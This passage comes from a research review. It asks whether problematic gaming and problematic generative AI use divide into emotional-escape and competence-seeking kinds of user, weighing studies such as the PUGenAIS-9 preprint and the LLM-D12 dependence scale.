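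A study of patients in treatment gave a similar result, but its analysis left out motives, so it could not have identified achievers or escapers. In *Subtyping treatment-seeking gaming disorder patients*, Granero, Fernández-Aranda and colleagues (2021) analysed the background, symptoms and personality of 107 people treated at a Spanish hospital between 2005 and 2019. They found two groups, 72 patients with a lower psychological impact and 35 with a higher one.

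A different method tests directly whether a set of scores reflects categories or a continuum. Kliem, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, applied it to 36,630 German pupils, mostly aged 14 to 16. They simulated one population made up of two distinct categories and another that varied smoothly, giving both the same general features as the real answers. They then ran the same analyses on the real and simulated data and calculated

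distance from the smooth simulation ÷ (distance from the smooth simulation + distance from the categorical simulation).

A result below 0.5 means the real data look more like a continuum. The result was 0.31 for symptoms based on the DSM-5 and 0.18 for those based on the ICD-11. Pupils with many symptoms therefore seem to be at the far end of the same range as everyone else.

This is strong evidence against a natural boundary between disordered and ordinary players, but it doesn't settle whether players have different reasons for playing. The analysis covered symptoms, and escape was the only motive among them. Running the same analysis on escape and achievement scores would test the two-kinds claim better than another latent profile analysis, which, as Kliem and colleagues point out, often assumes that categories exist.

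### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers put into the analysis. For example, *Maladaptive Personality Functioning and Psychopathological Symptoms in Problematic Video Game Players* compares four groups that, according to Granero and colleagues, were formed from playing time and answers to a gaming disorder questionnaire. "Passionate" players spent 4.0 hours a day on games and had few symptoms, while "preoccupied" players spent 2.9 hours and had many more. Because the group that played more had fewer symptoms, the two differ in kind, but the difference is between playing a lot and having problems, and motives were not used to form the groups.

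Chew's choice of measures may have made a severity gradient more likely to appear. Depression, anxiety and stress had correlations of 0.79 to 0.84 with one another, so the analysis counted nearly the same distress three times. It also left out impulsivity and self-esteem, which had helped to distinguish the groups in Billieux and colleagues' study.

The results also depend on which players a researcher surveys. If the survey includes everyone who has opened a game in the past year, someone who plays a puzzle on the train will rate escape, competition and every other motive low, while someone who plays every night will rate them higher. The largest difference between players will be how much gaming matters to them. Most of that difference disappears if the researcher surveys only people who play for 28 hours a week, which makes it easier to see differences in what they want from a game. This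 could explain why Larrieu and colleagues found competitive players and escapers while Chew found high, moderate and low risk, even though both used the same motives questionnaire.

Researchers also have to decide how many groups to keep. In the Swedish study, the usual measures of fit kept improving up to six groups, the largest number tested. Jildenstål and colleagues chose four because the fifth was small and resembled one they already had. In the Chinese study, four groups fitted slightly better than three on some measures, but a significance test did not support adding a fourth. These are reasonable decisions, but a continuum would also produce a fit that keeps improving as groups are added.

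The same player can be classified very differently depending on whom he is compared with and what questions he is asked. Billieux and colleagues would probably have called Samir, who plays both to forget his job search and to feel useful, a hard-core gamer. In the Chinese study, his closest match would be the escapers, and in Singapore he would probably be in the high-risk group.

### Whether achievement marks the safe players

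Even without two distinct groups, the achievement motive might still be useful if it identified heavy players who come to no harm. Two large reviews tested how closely each motive goes with symptoms of gaming disorder. Wang and Cheng (2022), in *The Associations Between Gaming Motivation and Internet Gaming Disorder*, combined 49 reports covering 52,254 people in 23 countries. Bäcklund, Elbe and colleagues (2022), in *Gaming motivations and gaming disorder symptoms*, also found 49 studies and could combine the results of 46, with about 49,000 participants. The average correlations with symptoms were:

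| Motive | Wang and Cheng | Bäcklund and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 0.40 | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Achievement, overall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Advancement | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Competition | 0.31 | 0.29 and 0.31 |

Where the table gives two figures, Bäcklund and colleagues averaged the results of two questionnaires separately. The reviews draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent results would be.

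Players with a stronger achievement motive also tend to have more symptoms. Among 1,000 players with normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.40 means that the 100 with the strongest escape motive would include about 27 of the 100 with the most symptoms. With a correlation of 0.32, the 100 with the strongest achievement motive would include about 23. Chance alone would give 10. An evaluator who ruled out a problem in the players with the strongest achievement motive would therefore miss almost as many severe cases as one who ruled it out in those with the strongest escape motive.

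The true difference between the motives may be even smaller, because escape is one of the criteria for IGD and achievement is not, which raises escape's correlation with symptoms. Wang and Cheng estimated that correlation at 0.47 in more individualistic regions and 0.25 in less individualistic ones. Escape may not be the stronger warning sign in less individualistic regions, although they did not make the same comparison for achievement.

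The achievement scales cover rank, progress and beating other people, which isn't quite the same as feeling capable, so perhaps only wanting status is risky. Bäcklund and colleagues also combined four studies of how competent players felt while playing, and that feeling had a correlation of only 0.15 with symptoms, which was not statistically significant. But the four studies varied widely, and the plausible range for the average ran from slightly below zero to 0.33, so a link as strong as the one for achievement remains possible.

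The strongest correlation in the same review was between symptoms and playing to avoid guilt, anxiety or feeling bad about oneself (0.68, in three studies). This motive is distinct from both escape and achievement. A player who has to win tonight to avoid feeling like a failure would score high on it, and probably on achievement too, so we couldn't tell just from his wish to win how he feels when he can't play.

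These correlations can't show that either motive causes gaming disorder. Also, many of the studies recruited committed players, so the averages may not apply to occasional players.

### How often one player has both motives

Escape and competition correlated at 0.67 in Chew's Singapore sample and at 0.40 in Sweden, where Jildenstål and colleagues used the same questionnaire. If players divided neatly into those who play to escape and those who play to achieve, a high score on one motive would usually go with a low score on the other, and the correlation would be negative.

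Imagine that a researcher labels the top 100 of 1,000 players on escape as "escapers" and the top 100 on competition as "achievers". If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the correlation determines how many players get both labels:

| Correlation between the motives | Players with both labels | "Escapers" who are below average on competition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 10 | 50 |
| 0.40 (as in Sweden) | 27 | 23 |
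| 0.67 (as in Singapore) | 44 | 7 |

By the Singapore figure, 44 of the 100 escapers are also achievers. Only 7 are, like Ruth, less interested in competing than the average player. A researcher who put each player in just one group would have to choose one for those 44 people, and small changes in their answers could change which group they were put in.

The calculation is only as accurate as the correlation it uses. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which makes motives look more closely related than they are, while imprecise questions have the opposite effect. The overlap would also probably be smaller among heavy players alone, because casual players who score low on everything help raise the correlation. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a minority of pure escapers or pure achievers, and Billieux and colleagues may well have found some.

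Gaming research has established that escape and achievement are two motives that questionnaires can measure, and that a player can have either, both or neither. They are worth measuring separately. In the Swedish sample, for instance, escape correlated with anxiety, low mood and similar problems at 0.33, while competition correlated with them at −0.12. But the research has not established that players fall into two kinds. The first premise holds only in a weaker form, in which each player has a score on both motives and neither score is enough to tell whether he is at risk.

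## The study that called problematic AI use emotional

Sun and colleagues posted their study as a preprint in October 2025. They conclude that problematic use of generative AI resembles the emotionally vulnerable kind of gaming disorder and not a competence-based kind. The data give some support to the first claim, but the study did not test the second, because the survey did not measure whether people used AI to feel capable.

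### How the study worked

Sun and colleagues wrote about 40 questions on generative AI, based on the nine criteria for IGD, interviews with 12 people and two focus groups. They narrowed these to 31, then kept the question that best represented each criterion. The result is the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale (PUGenAIS-9). It asks, for example, whether in the past year a person often felt insecure without access to generative AI, or tried to use it less and failed. The questions cover generative AI in general, so one person may answer about a companion app and another about a coding tool.

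Sun and colleagues recruited two samples of adults through online survey panels between November 2024 and April 2025, each with participants from China and the United States. They used the first sample (1,508 people) to build the scale and the second (1,426 people) to check it. They also asked about ADHD symptoms, self-esteem, loneliness, stress, rumination (repeatedly going over the same thoughts and feelings), skill with AI, trust in AI and what people used it for.

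A latent profile analysis of the nine answers produced four groups. In the second sample they looked like this:

| Profile | People | Share of sample | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 491 | 34% | 12.4 |
| Low risk | 436 | 31% | 22.4 |
| Moderate risk | 359 | 25% | 31.1 |
| High risk | 140 | 10% | 41.3 |

Across the two samples, the high-risk group made up 5% to 10% of participants. That figure doesn't estimate how many people have a disorder, because the groups came from a statistical analysis and no clinician interviewed participants to see how much harm their use was doing.

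The study used two further analyses to look for an explanation. A regression estimated how much each personal characteristic changed the odds of belonging to each of the other profiles rather than the minimal one, holding the other characteristics constant. A network analysis then linked any two of the nine symptoms that remained related after accounting for the other seven. A symptom is central in this network if it has many strong links.

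### The case for an emotional explanation

People with higher scores were more distressed, and they felt closer to the AI. What they thought of its abilities made almost no difference.

| Measure | Correlation with problematic use | Did it predict a person's profile in the regression? |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD symptoms | 0.52 | Yes |
| Rumination | 0.40 | Yes |
| Emotional connection with AI | 0.34 | Yes |
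| Stress | 0.30 | Yes |
| Using AI for emotional support | 0.27 | No |
| Loneliness | 0.24 | No |
| Using AI for professional tasks | 0.19 | No |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 0.06 | No |
| AI literacy (self-rated skill) | −0.01 | Two of its five parts did |

The high-risk group scored on average 8.6 points higher on emotional connection than the minimal group. By the study's regression estimates, a gap of that size multiplies the odds of being in the high-risk group rather than the minimal one by about five. The corresponding gaps in rumination and stress multiply the odds by about 1.9 and 1.6.

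The people who trusted AI's competence most did not have clearly higher scores for problematic use. This counts against the rival explanation that people struggle to stop using AI because it works so well. Poor technical skill doesn't explain problematic use either.

Other research supports the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. The wish to escape and the wish for company partly explained the link. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) also describes a study of Chinese college students in which depression was associated with using conversational AI for companionship but not for learning.

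The regression estimated 117 coefficients, of which about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The results for rumination, stress and emotional connection are probably too strong to be due to chance. But the high-risk group had fewer than four people per predictor, which is so few that a variable that failed to reach significance could still matter. Emotional connection may also be a result of heavy use, since someone who talks to a chatbot every day for months may grow fond of it.

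### Three meanings of competence

In gaming research, competence is something the player wants to feel. Sun and colleagues instead measured trust in the AI's competence, which is a belief about the machine, and AI literacy, which is how skilled people think they are at using AI. Neither measure shows whether someone wants to feel capable.

Piotr, who spends his nights building an app for his cycling club, is a competence-seeking user. He stays up because every repair makes him feel more able than he did the day before. Yet he could score low on both trust and skill in the survey. Suppose the chatbot's code has broken his app twice, so he doesn't trust it, and he rates his own skill as poor because he only started in the spring. A translator who has worked with chatbots for years might trust them, use them expertly and stop work at five. She would score high on both measures, although her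 use isn't growing.

The study would therefore have found no link between trust and problematic use whether the sample contained hundreds of competence-seekers or none. Average trust in the AI's competence also hardly varied across the four profiles, ranging from 29.1 to 30.2, so it can't do much to tell them apart.

Lee, Lee and Choo's typology can't fill this gap, since it has no competence-seeking type. Their survey did measure innovativeness, the tendency to take up new technology early, which is slightly closer to competence-seeking. Each extra point on this trait raised the odds of being in the high-risk group by 22%. This is weak evidence of competence-seeking, because plenty of people try new tools without wanting to master them. If anything, though, it fits badly with the idea that only emotional needs are involved.

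Sun and colleagues also describe problematic users as having weakened critical literacy. They base this on a regression in which people who rated themselves better at judging AI's answers were less likely to be in the low- and moderate-risk groups. The regression did not show this for the high-risk group, whose members gave themselves the highest average rating for critical evaluation, at 32.0 against 31.3 in the minimal group. These high-risk users may have been overconfident, but the survey didn't test how well anyone could spot a wrong answer.

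### Four profiles along one line

The four profiles range from less to more severe. People in a higher profile reported more of every symptom, but the pattern of symptoms was much the same across profiles. Sun and colleagues recognise this and describe problematic use as having a "unidimensional rather than multidimensional structure".

The choice of four groups was also not entirely clear-cut. The main measures of fit kept improving up to six groups, the largest number tested. The same happened in the Swedish gaming study, and it would also happen if users varied along a continuum instead of forming distinct groups. Sun and colleagues reasonably stopped at four because a significance test did not support a fifth.

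These nine questions follow the IGD criteria, which include no competence motive, so no analysis of them could have found a competence-seeking group.

What people used AI for gives some idea of who was in the high-risk group. Participants rated each kind of use from 1 to 5:

| Use of AI | Minimal risk | High risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 2.48 | 3.74 | 1.26 |
| Creative work | 3.02 | 3.94 | 0.92 |
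| Repetitive tasks | 3.03 | 3.89 | 0.86 |
| Professional tasks | 3.04 | 3.88 | 0.84 |

Emotional support shows the largest difference, which supports Sun and colleagues' reading. But the high-risk group doesn't look like people who mainly want comfort. They used AI more for everything, and they still used it slightly more for professional tasks than for emotional support. They also estimated that AI did 68% of the work they shared with it, compared with 55% in the minimal group.

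The averages could also combine two kinds of user. For example, 70 of the 140 high-risk people might have resembled Nadia, rating emotional support at 4.5 and professional tasks at 3.2, while the other 70 resembled Piotr, with ratings of 3.0 and 4.6. The group's averages would then be 3.75 and 3.90, almost exactly what the study found. But all 140 might instead have used AI heavily for both purposes. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to check whether the high-risk people who used AI most for comfort were the ones who used it least for work.

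Neither loneliness nor emotional-support use predicted a person's profile in the regression. High-risk people were still lonelier, averaging 23.5 on a scale from 8 to 32, against 18.5 in the minimal group. Lonely people also tend to be stressed and to ruminate, so loneliness added little once the regression had accounted for those. That's a good reason not to dismiss loneliness. The same reasoning applies to professional use, so its lack of significance can't show that problematic use has nothing to do with work.

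Some people in the high-risk group may simply have agreed with most of the survey's items. The group gave the highest average ratings for nearly every kind of use and every source of opinion about AI, including academic articles. Its reported ages have a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 36, which is impossible for adults aged 18 to 100, so either the data or the table contains an error. Careless answers can't explain everything, because the group was no more optimistic about technology than the minimal group and had lower self-esteem. Sun and colleagues also removed people who failed attention checks, but in a group of 140, a couple of dozen careless participants could noticeably raise the averages.

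### Attention problems as the strongest link

Problematic AI use correlated most strongly with ADHD symptoms, at 0.52. The high-risk group averaged 23.3 on the ADHD checklist and the minimal group 15.2. People whose scores were higher by that amount had about 4.5 times the odds of being in the high-risk group, even with rumination and stress held constant. ADHD symptoms also predicted membership of the moderate- and low-risk groups.

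In the typology that Sun and colleagues borrowed, this points towards a different type, because Ko and colleagues describe their patients with ADHD as partly similar to Lee, Lee and Choo's impulsive or aggressive type. Concluding from the largest correlation that problematic AI use resembles impulsive gaming disorder would also go too far. The high-risk group was distressed as well as distractible, and the study can't show whether the same people were both.

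The ADHD link is probably somewhat inflated. The checklist includes the statement "I am easily distracted", and one of the nine questions about AI is whether thinking about it distracts the person from work or homework. Someone who is easily distracted in general might agree with both. Even so, any account of heavy chatbot use should include attention problems, because a man who opens a chatbot to check one date and is still there an hour later may be neither unhappy nor eager to improve at anything.

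### Escape as both symptom and explanation

The escape question is whether you have "regularly used GenAI to take your mind off your problems". Its average score was the second highest of the nine, after preoccupation, and Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that people use AI to manage their feelings. But, as in the gaming studies, escape counts towards the score it is supposed to explain, so part of the link with distress is built into the scale.

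Escape was also the least connected symptom in the symptom network in one sample and the second least in the other. Sun and colleagues count this as support too, suggesting that escape and preoccupation are where problematic use begins rather than what holds it together. But a highly central escape symptom would have fitted an emotional explanation at least as well, so this result is a weak test of that explanation. The data also came from a single point in time, so they can't show which symptom came first.

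Ordinary players show the same pattern. In *Network analyses of internet gaming disorder symptoms*, Gomez, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2022) analysed the nine IGD symptoms in 968 adults, most of whom had no gaming problem. Escape had the highest average but was the least central. A common but poorly connected escape symptom therefore doesn't identify an emotionally vulnerable subtype, and it fits equally well with the 29 experts' judgement that escape is a poor sign of disordered gaming.

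In the same gaming study, the two most central symptoms were loss of control and continuing to play despite problems. Sun and colleagues instead report that the study found conflict, withdrawal and tolerance to be central. Withdrawal and tolerance came next, but negative consequences, the closest match to conflict, were less central than average. The two networks are alike in some ways, but less than Sun and colleagues' comparison suggests.

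A symptom's place in a network also depends on what else the network includes. *Associations of psychological distress, gaming motives and internet gaming disorder in adolescents* (2026) surveyed 3,795 middle school pupils in Hangzhou and included emotional distress and gaming motives alongside gaming disorder symptoms. In the network with depression, escape was one of the symptoms linking the sets of measures. The AI network contained only the nine symptoms, so it could not show whether escape connects problematic use to distress.

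### Differences between the two countries

Before comparing questionnaire scores from two countries, researchers check for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a problem give the same answers in both. The PUGenAIS-9 passed this check for men and women but only partly for China and the United States. Sun and colleagues had to let four of the nine questions work differently in the two countries. They nevertheless conclude that the scale performs consistently across nationality.

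The problem matters because the profile analysis put both countries together. The group sizes in the second sample show how differently people answered:

| Profile | United States (726 people) | China (700 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 53% | 15% |
| Low risk | 18% | 43% |
| Moderate risk | 13% | 37% |
| High risk | 15% | 4% |

About two-thirds of the Americans were in one of the two extreme groups, compared with a fifth of the Chinese participants. The Americans may actually have included more untroubled users and more troubled ones. Or Chinese participants may have been more reluctant to choose the ends of the scale, in which case the profiles partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Running the analysis separately in each country would help settle this.

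The table also complicates a comparison with gaming. Sun and colleagues link the national differences in their data to the high rate of gaming disorder in East Asia, which one review put at 12%, compared with about 3% worldwide. Chinese participants had higher average scores, but Americans were more than three times as likely to be in the high-risk group, which most resembles people with a disorder.

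### Evidence since the study

As of December 2026, the study still appears to be a preprint, with no direct replication or published reply. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues had already objected that "ChatGPT addiction" is not a sound construct, and Sun and colleagues chose the term "problematic use" partly in response to such objections.

*Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* (2026) uses the same two methods, latent profiles and a symptom network, but a different set of eight questions. This makes it a useful parallel, but it can't confirm the PUGenAIS-9 results. Its profiles are based on loss of control, compulsive use and avoidance of academic work, and they don't separate emotional reasons for using AI from a wish to feel capable.

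The closest thing to a direct test comes from Chen, Miao and Yang (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*. They asked 1,258 Chinese university students about four motives for using AI, along with their personality, mental health and dependence on AI. When they considered all these measures together, the standardised coefficients for the motives were:

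| Motive for using AI | Link with dependence |
|---|---|
| Escape | 0.34 |
| Social contact | 0.13 |
| Instrumental (getting information or help) | 0.11 |
| Entertainment | 0.01 (not significant) |

Escape clearly had the strongest link to dependence, which supports the emotional half of Sun and colleagues' conclusion. But students with stronger instrumental motives were also more dependent, and that link was nearly as strong as the one for social contact. The study may understate it, because almost all the students agreed that they use AI to get things done (the average instrumental score was 10.3 out of 12), so their answers don't distinguish them very well.

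Chen and colleagues did not measure competence-seeking either. Looking up a train time is an instrumental use, but people don't generally do it to feel capable. They also measured self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can deal with challenges, and found no link with dependence. Self-efficacy is also different from wanting to feel capable, since people may want to get better at things whether or not they are confident.

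Other results are harder to fit into an emotional account. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (2026) surveyed students three times and found that those who depended more on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. If dependence were mainly a form of escape, they should have been more inclined to avoid them. The paper suggests that its scale may have picked out students who were busy with coursework, because its items cover matters such as competitive pressure and wanting reassurance from AI. "Dependence" on that scale may be closer to Piotr's situation than to Nadia's.

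Research on emotional dependence often leaves out motives as well. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (2026) found that adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. They may have been looking for a safe source of reassurance, but by its own account the study did not directly measure why they used AI for emotional support.

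### How to test the contrast directly

Sun and colleagues found that people who report many problems with their AI use tend to be more distressed and distractible than other users, to feel closer to the AI, and to use it more for both work and comfort. This is a good reason to ask about someone's mood and attention when they say they can't cut down. It would take a different survey to find out whether competence-seekers have the same problems.

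A study testing this distinction would need to ask every participant about both motives. One set of questions would cover relief from distress, such as "I use it when I can't bear my own thoughts", and another would cover feeling capable, such as "I keep going because I like finding out what I can do". Trust in the AI and skill in using it would be separate measures. The researchers would leave the escape question out of the problem score, because including it would automatically link escape to higher scores. They could also use the LLM-D12, a questionnaire that scores instrumental and relational dependence separately, to see whether each motive is linked to a different kind of dependence.

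The survey would also have to find enough people with problems. If 5% to 10% of users are at high risk, a researcher would need to screen between 3,000 and 6,000 people to find 300 of them. The researcher could then look for different kinds of user within the high-risk group, where severity varies less. If there were two kinds, one would score higher on relief and the other on feeling capable. If nearly everyone scored high on both, the distinction would be of little use for sorting them.

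Both ideas are about why use grows, so participants would have to answer the survey more than once and share their usage records. Dagnino and colleagues also call for experiments and for studies that follow people over time. With monthly surveys over a year, researchers could see whether Nadia's hours rise after her loneliest weeks and Piotr's after he finishes something difficult. The emotional account would gain support if distress predicted later problems and the wish to feel capable did not, provided the survey measured both equally well.

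Researchers could go further with an experiment that recruits heavy users who report loneliness and offers a randomly chosen half of them a place in a weekly local group. If those people then spent less time with their chatbots than the others did, relief from loneliness was probably part of the reason they had used chatbots so much. The same offer should make little difference to how much someone like Piotr uses a chatbot.

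## Whether chatbot users fall into two kinds

Chatbot users could fall into an emotional kind and a competence-seeking kind even if gamers don't. Researchers have rarely looked for those two kinds directly. They have mostly asked what people rely on a chatbot for rather than why their use has grown, but the answers still help test the second premise. If that premise is true, surveys should show one group who, like Nadia, rely on a chatbot for company and little else, and another who, like Piotr, rely on it for tasks and little else.

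### A questionnaire with two scores

The LLM-D12 gives separate scores for relational and instrumental dependence on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. To build it, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (*LLM-D12*, 2025) wrote 26 statements about feeling understood by a chatbot, bonding with it, getting more done with it and relying on it for decisions. They asked 526 people in the UK to rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

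They dropped seven statements because people who seemed more dependent on the rest of the questionnaire did not reliably agree with them more. On a random half of the sample, they then ran a factor analysis, which looks for sets of statements whose answers rise and fall together. They dropped seven more statements that fitted poorly or overlapped with others. The remaining 12 formed two sets of six, and the same two sets fitted the other half of the sample well. These are two statements from each set:

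| Form of dependence | Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" | 3.9 |
| Instrumental | "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" | 2.8 |
| Relational | "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" | 2.9 |
| Relational | "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" | 2.4 |

Both scores are reliable in the sense that people answered the six statements in each set consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for instrumental dependence and 0.91 for relational dependence. A model with two forms of dependence fitted the answers much better than a model with one.

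Even so, the two forms of dependence overlap a lot. The figures imply a correlation of 0.71 between them, or 0.59 by another method. One common check requires each form to explain more of the variation in answers to its own statements than it shares with the other form. Instrumental dependence narrowly passed, explaining 50.4% and sharing 50.3%. The correlation between people's actual scores is somewhat lower because their answers contain random error. After allowing for that error, and assuming normally distributed scores, the 100 most relationally dependent of 1,000 users would include between 33 and 40 of the 100 most instrumentally dependent, compared with 10 by chance.

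Two later studies found the same two sets of statements in German and Turkish. In *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model dependency scale*, Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026) tested the scale on 402 German-speaking users. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*, Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) tested it on 387 people in Turkey and had to remove one relational statement to make the statistical model fit.

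So relying on a chatbot for company probably differs from relying on it for decisions. But scoring the two separately doesn't show that users fall into two kinds, just as marking maths and French separately doesn't show that pupils divide into mathematicians and linguists.

The instrumental score is also a poor measure of competence-seeking. Four of its six statements concern decisions, and someone might agree with them out of self-doubt. Piotr, who makes his own decisions about his app and enjoys doing so, could disagree with all four. Yankouskaya and colleagues tried a statement about feeling empowered by the chatbot, which sounds closer to Piotr's reason for carrying on. It fitted the instrumental set well, but they removed it because it overlapped too much with a statement about workload.

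### Looking for groups of users

*Uncovering the Nexus Between Attitudes Toward LLMs and Problematic Dependency on Them* (Rahman, Ali and Yankouskaya, 2026) reports a latent profile analysis of the same UK sample. The analysis grouped people by instrumental dependence, relational dependence, acceptance of AI and fear of AI, and found two profiles. "Dependence-oriented" users were more accepting of AI, more relationally dependent, and more depressed and anxious. "Independence-oriented" users hardly relied on chatbots for company and used them pragmatically.

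One group was therefore more dependent than the other. The study did not find a relational group and an instrumental one, though such groups could still exist. Two of the four measures were of attitudes toward AI, so the groups partly reflect how much people like it. With only two groups, people who depend on a chatbot purely for tasks might also have been counted among the "independent" users. Still, the sample allowed a fair test of the claim that users fall into two kinds, and the results did not support it.

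*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) found five groups among 467 adults in the United States and the UK who talk to AI socially. It grouped them using five measures, including how much usefulness motivates them to talk to the AI and how connected they feel to it. The table shows these two measures and loneliness, which the study compared across the groups afterwards. All three scores run from 1 to 7.

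| Group | Share of users | Usefulness as a motive | Sense of connection | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 5.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 7.0 | 6.7 | 2.6 |

The people who felt closest to their AI were also the most motivated by its usefulness. Sahandi and Banks conclude that the two go together and that the groups lie along a continuum. The one exception is that the disengaged group cared slightly more about usefulness than the neutral group did, by 0.2, but felt much less connected. Such a small difference is weak evidence for distinct types of user.

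The study recruited only people who use AI socially, so its sample can't show whether chatbot users fall into two kinds. Someone like Piotr would not have been eligible. The most bonded group, with about 30 members, also gave almost the highest possible answer on usefulness, so a few of them may simply agree with any survey statement.

The most bonded users were the least lonely, which counts against treating companionship as a sign of emotional vulnerability. However, group membership accounted for only 4% of the differences in loneliness. The AI may have relieved these users' loneliness, or they may have had good company to begin with, and we can't tell which from a single survey.

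Other researchers have found groups that differ in more than severity. Sahandi and Banks list earlier typologies of people who use chatbots, voice assistants and similar devices, with between two and seven groups each. Liu and colleagues found seven groups among users of companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), one of these seven groups was less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. A single severity score would miss this pattern. However, the pattern separates loneliness from problematic use, and doesn't separate people who seek comfort from people who seek competence.

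Research on students comes closer to the gaming distinction. *Differentiation under pressure* suggests that graduate students who are short of time may come to depend on AI through either anxiety or a drive to perform. In an earlier study that it describes, college students fell into four groups by how they engaged with AI: low, moderate, high, and engaged but critical. Negative feelings about studying predicted membership of all the highly engaged groups, so students who use AI heavily for work may also have an emotional reason for it.

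The number of groups is often a judgement call here too. Sahandi and Banks chose five, although six fitted better on one standard measure, because the sixth only split existing groups. In the student survey reported in *To cheat or not to cheat?*, the fit kept improving up to six groups, and the statistical tests did not show clearly where to stop adding groups.

### Different predictors for each form of dependence

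If instrumental and relational dependence had different causes, that might be a reason to treat the people who have them differently. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that trust in the chatbot and internet addiction were both linked more strongly to instrumental dependence than to relational dependence. People who mainly used a phone scored about two points higher on relational dependence than people who mainly used a computer, on a scale from 6 to 36, but no higher on instrumental dependence. People who spoke to the chatbot as well as typing scored about five points higher on relational dependence and two and a half points higher on instrumental dependence.

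Some of these differences do not hold across countries. In the UK, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) had a weak negative correlation with instrumental dependence and none with relational dependence. Liebherr and colleagues found that German speakers with a lower need for cognition were more relationally dependent. In Turkey, need for cognition was related to neither kind of dependence.

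In *Attached to the Algorithm*, Zapf, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026) gave 515 university staff and students the LLM-D12 and a questionnaire on adult attachment, meaning how people behave in close relationships. People high in attachment avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness, and people high in attachment anxiety fear rejection. Avoidance was the main predictor of instrumental dependence. Relational dependence rose step by step from secure people to those who were both anxious and avoidant. Younger adults were more relationally dependent than older ones, but age made no difference to instrumental dependence.

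These results show that the two scores measure different things, but they don't show that there are two kinds of user. Similarly, having a French-speaking parent would predict a pupil's marks in French but not in maths, and many pupils would still be good at both. In Zapf and colleagues' study, people who were both anxious and avoidant had the highest relational scores, and their instrumental scores were also slightly higher than those of people who were only avoidant. An evaluator who put them in one category would lose the information in their other score.

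The attachment results also fit the earlier point that instrumental dependence can have an emotional cause. An avoidant person may ask a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet because she dreads asking a colleague.

Few studies have asked about anything close to both motives in the gaming distinction. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) did so in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25. How strongly participants agreed that they were dependent on chatbots correlated at 0.37 with "I use AI chatbots to improve my abilities" and at 0.35 with "I use AI chatbots to manage my feelings."

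On this evidence, the wish to improve is linked to feeling dependent about as closely as the wish to manage emotions is. The 74 people who called themselves dependent typically agreed strongly with the statement about abilities and somewhat disagreed with the one about feelings. They also said their use had increased a lot, and both notions of dependence are about growing use. However, the sample leaned towards practical users, and only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. The survey also used only one question to measure each motive, and "improve my abilities" could mean either gaining a skill or producing better work.

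### Three types in users' own accounts

Most surveys can find only the types that their questions allow for. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, started instead from what people wrote about themselves on Reddit, a discussion site. They collected 794 posts and comments from 14 forums and analysed the 334 in which someone described their own addictive use. Three types emerged:

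- Escapist roleplay (125 cases): people become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters that they create with a chatbot.
- Pseudosocial companion (86 cases): people form a strong emotional attachment to a chatbot, often as a partner or friend.
- Epistemic rabbit hole (13 cases): people get caught up in the pursuit of information, with one question leading to another.

The remaining entries did not clearly fit any type. Shen and colleagues describe the types as ways of looking at a case, not as exclusive categories, and many roleplayers were also attached to their characters. When a case fitted two types, the three coders discussed it and agreed on a primary one.

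The distinction between roleplay and companionship is useful because the LLM-D12 has no obvious place for roleplay. Suppose a woman spends six hours a day directing a feud between two invented royal families. She doesn't tell the chatbot about her private life, think of it as a companion or ask it to make her decisions. She could score low on both forms of dependence and still be failing her exams. In 22 of the roleplay cases, people described escaping from their lives, and in 22 they described a history of excessive daydreaming. Some described both.

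Roleplay and companionship would both be closer to emotional use than to competence-seeking use. Only the rabbit hole might fit Piotr, and even there the attraction is finding things out, which needn't make anyone feel more capable. The 13 cases don't show that users like him are rare, because Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and someone who stays up asking a chatbot about Roman plumbing may never describe it that way.

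### When impersonal conversation goes with emotional dependence

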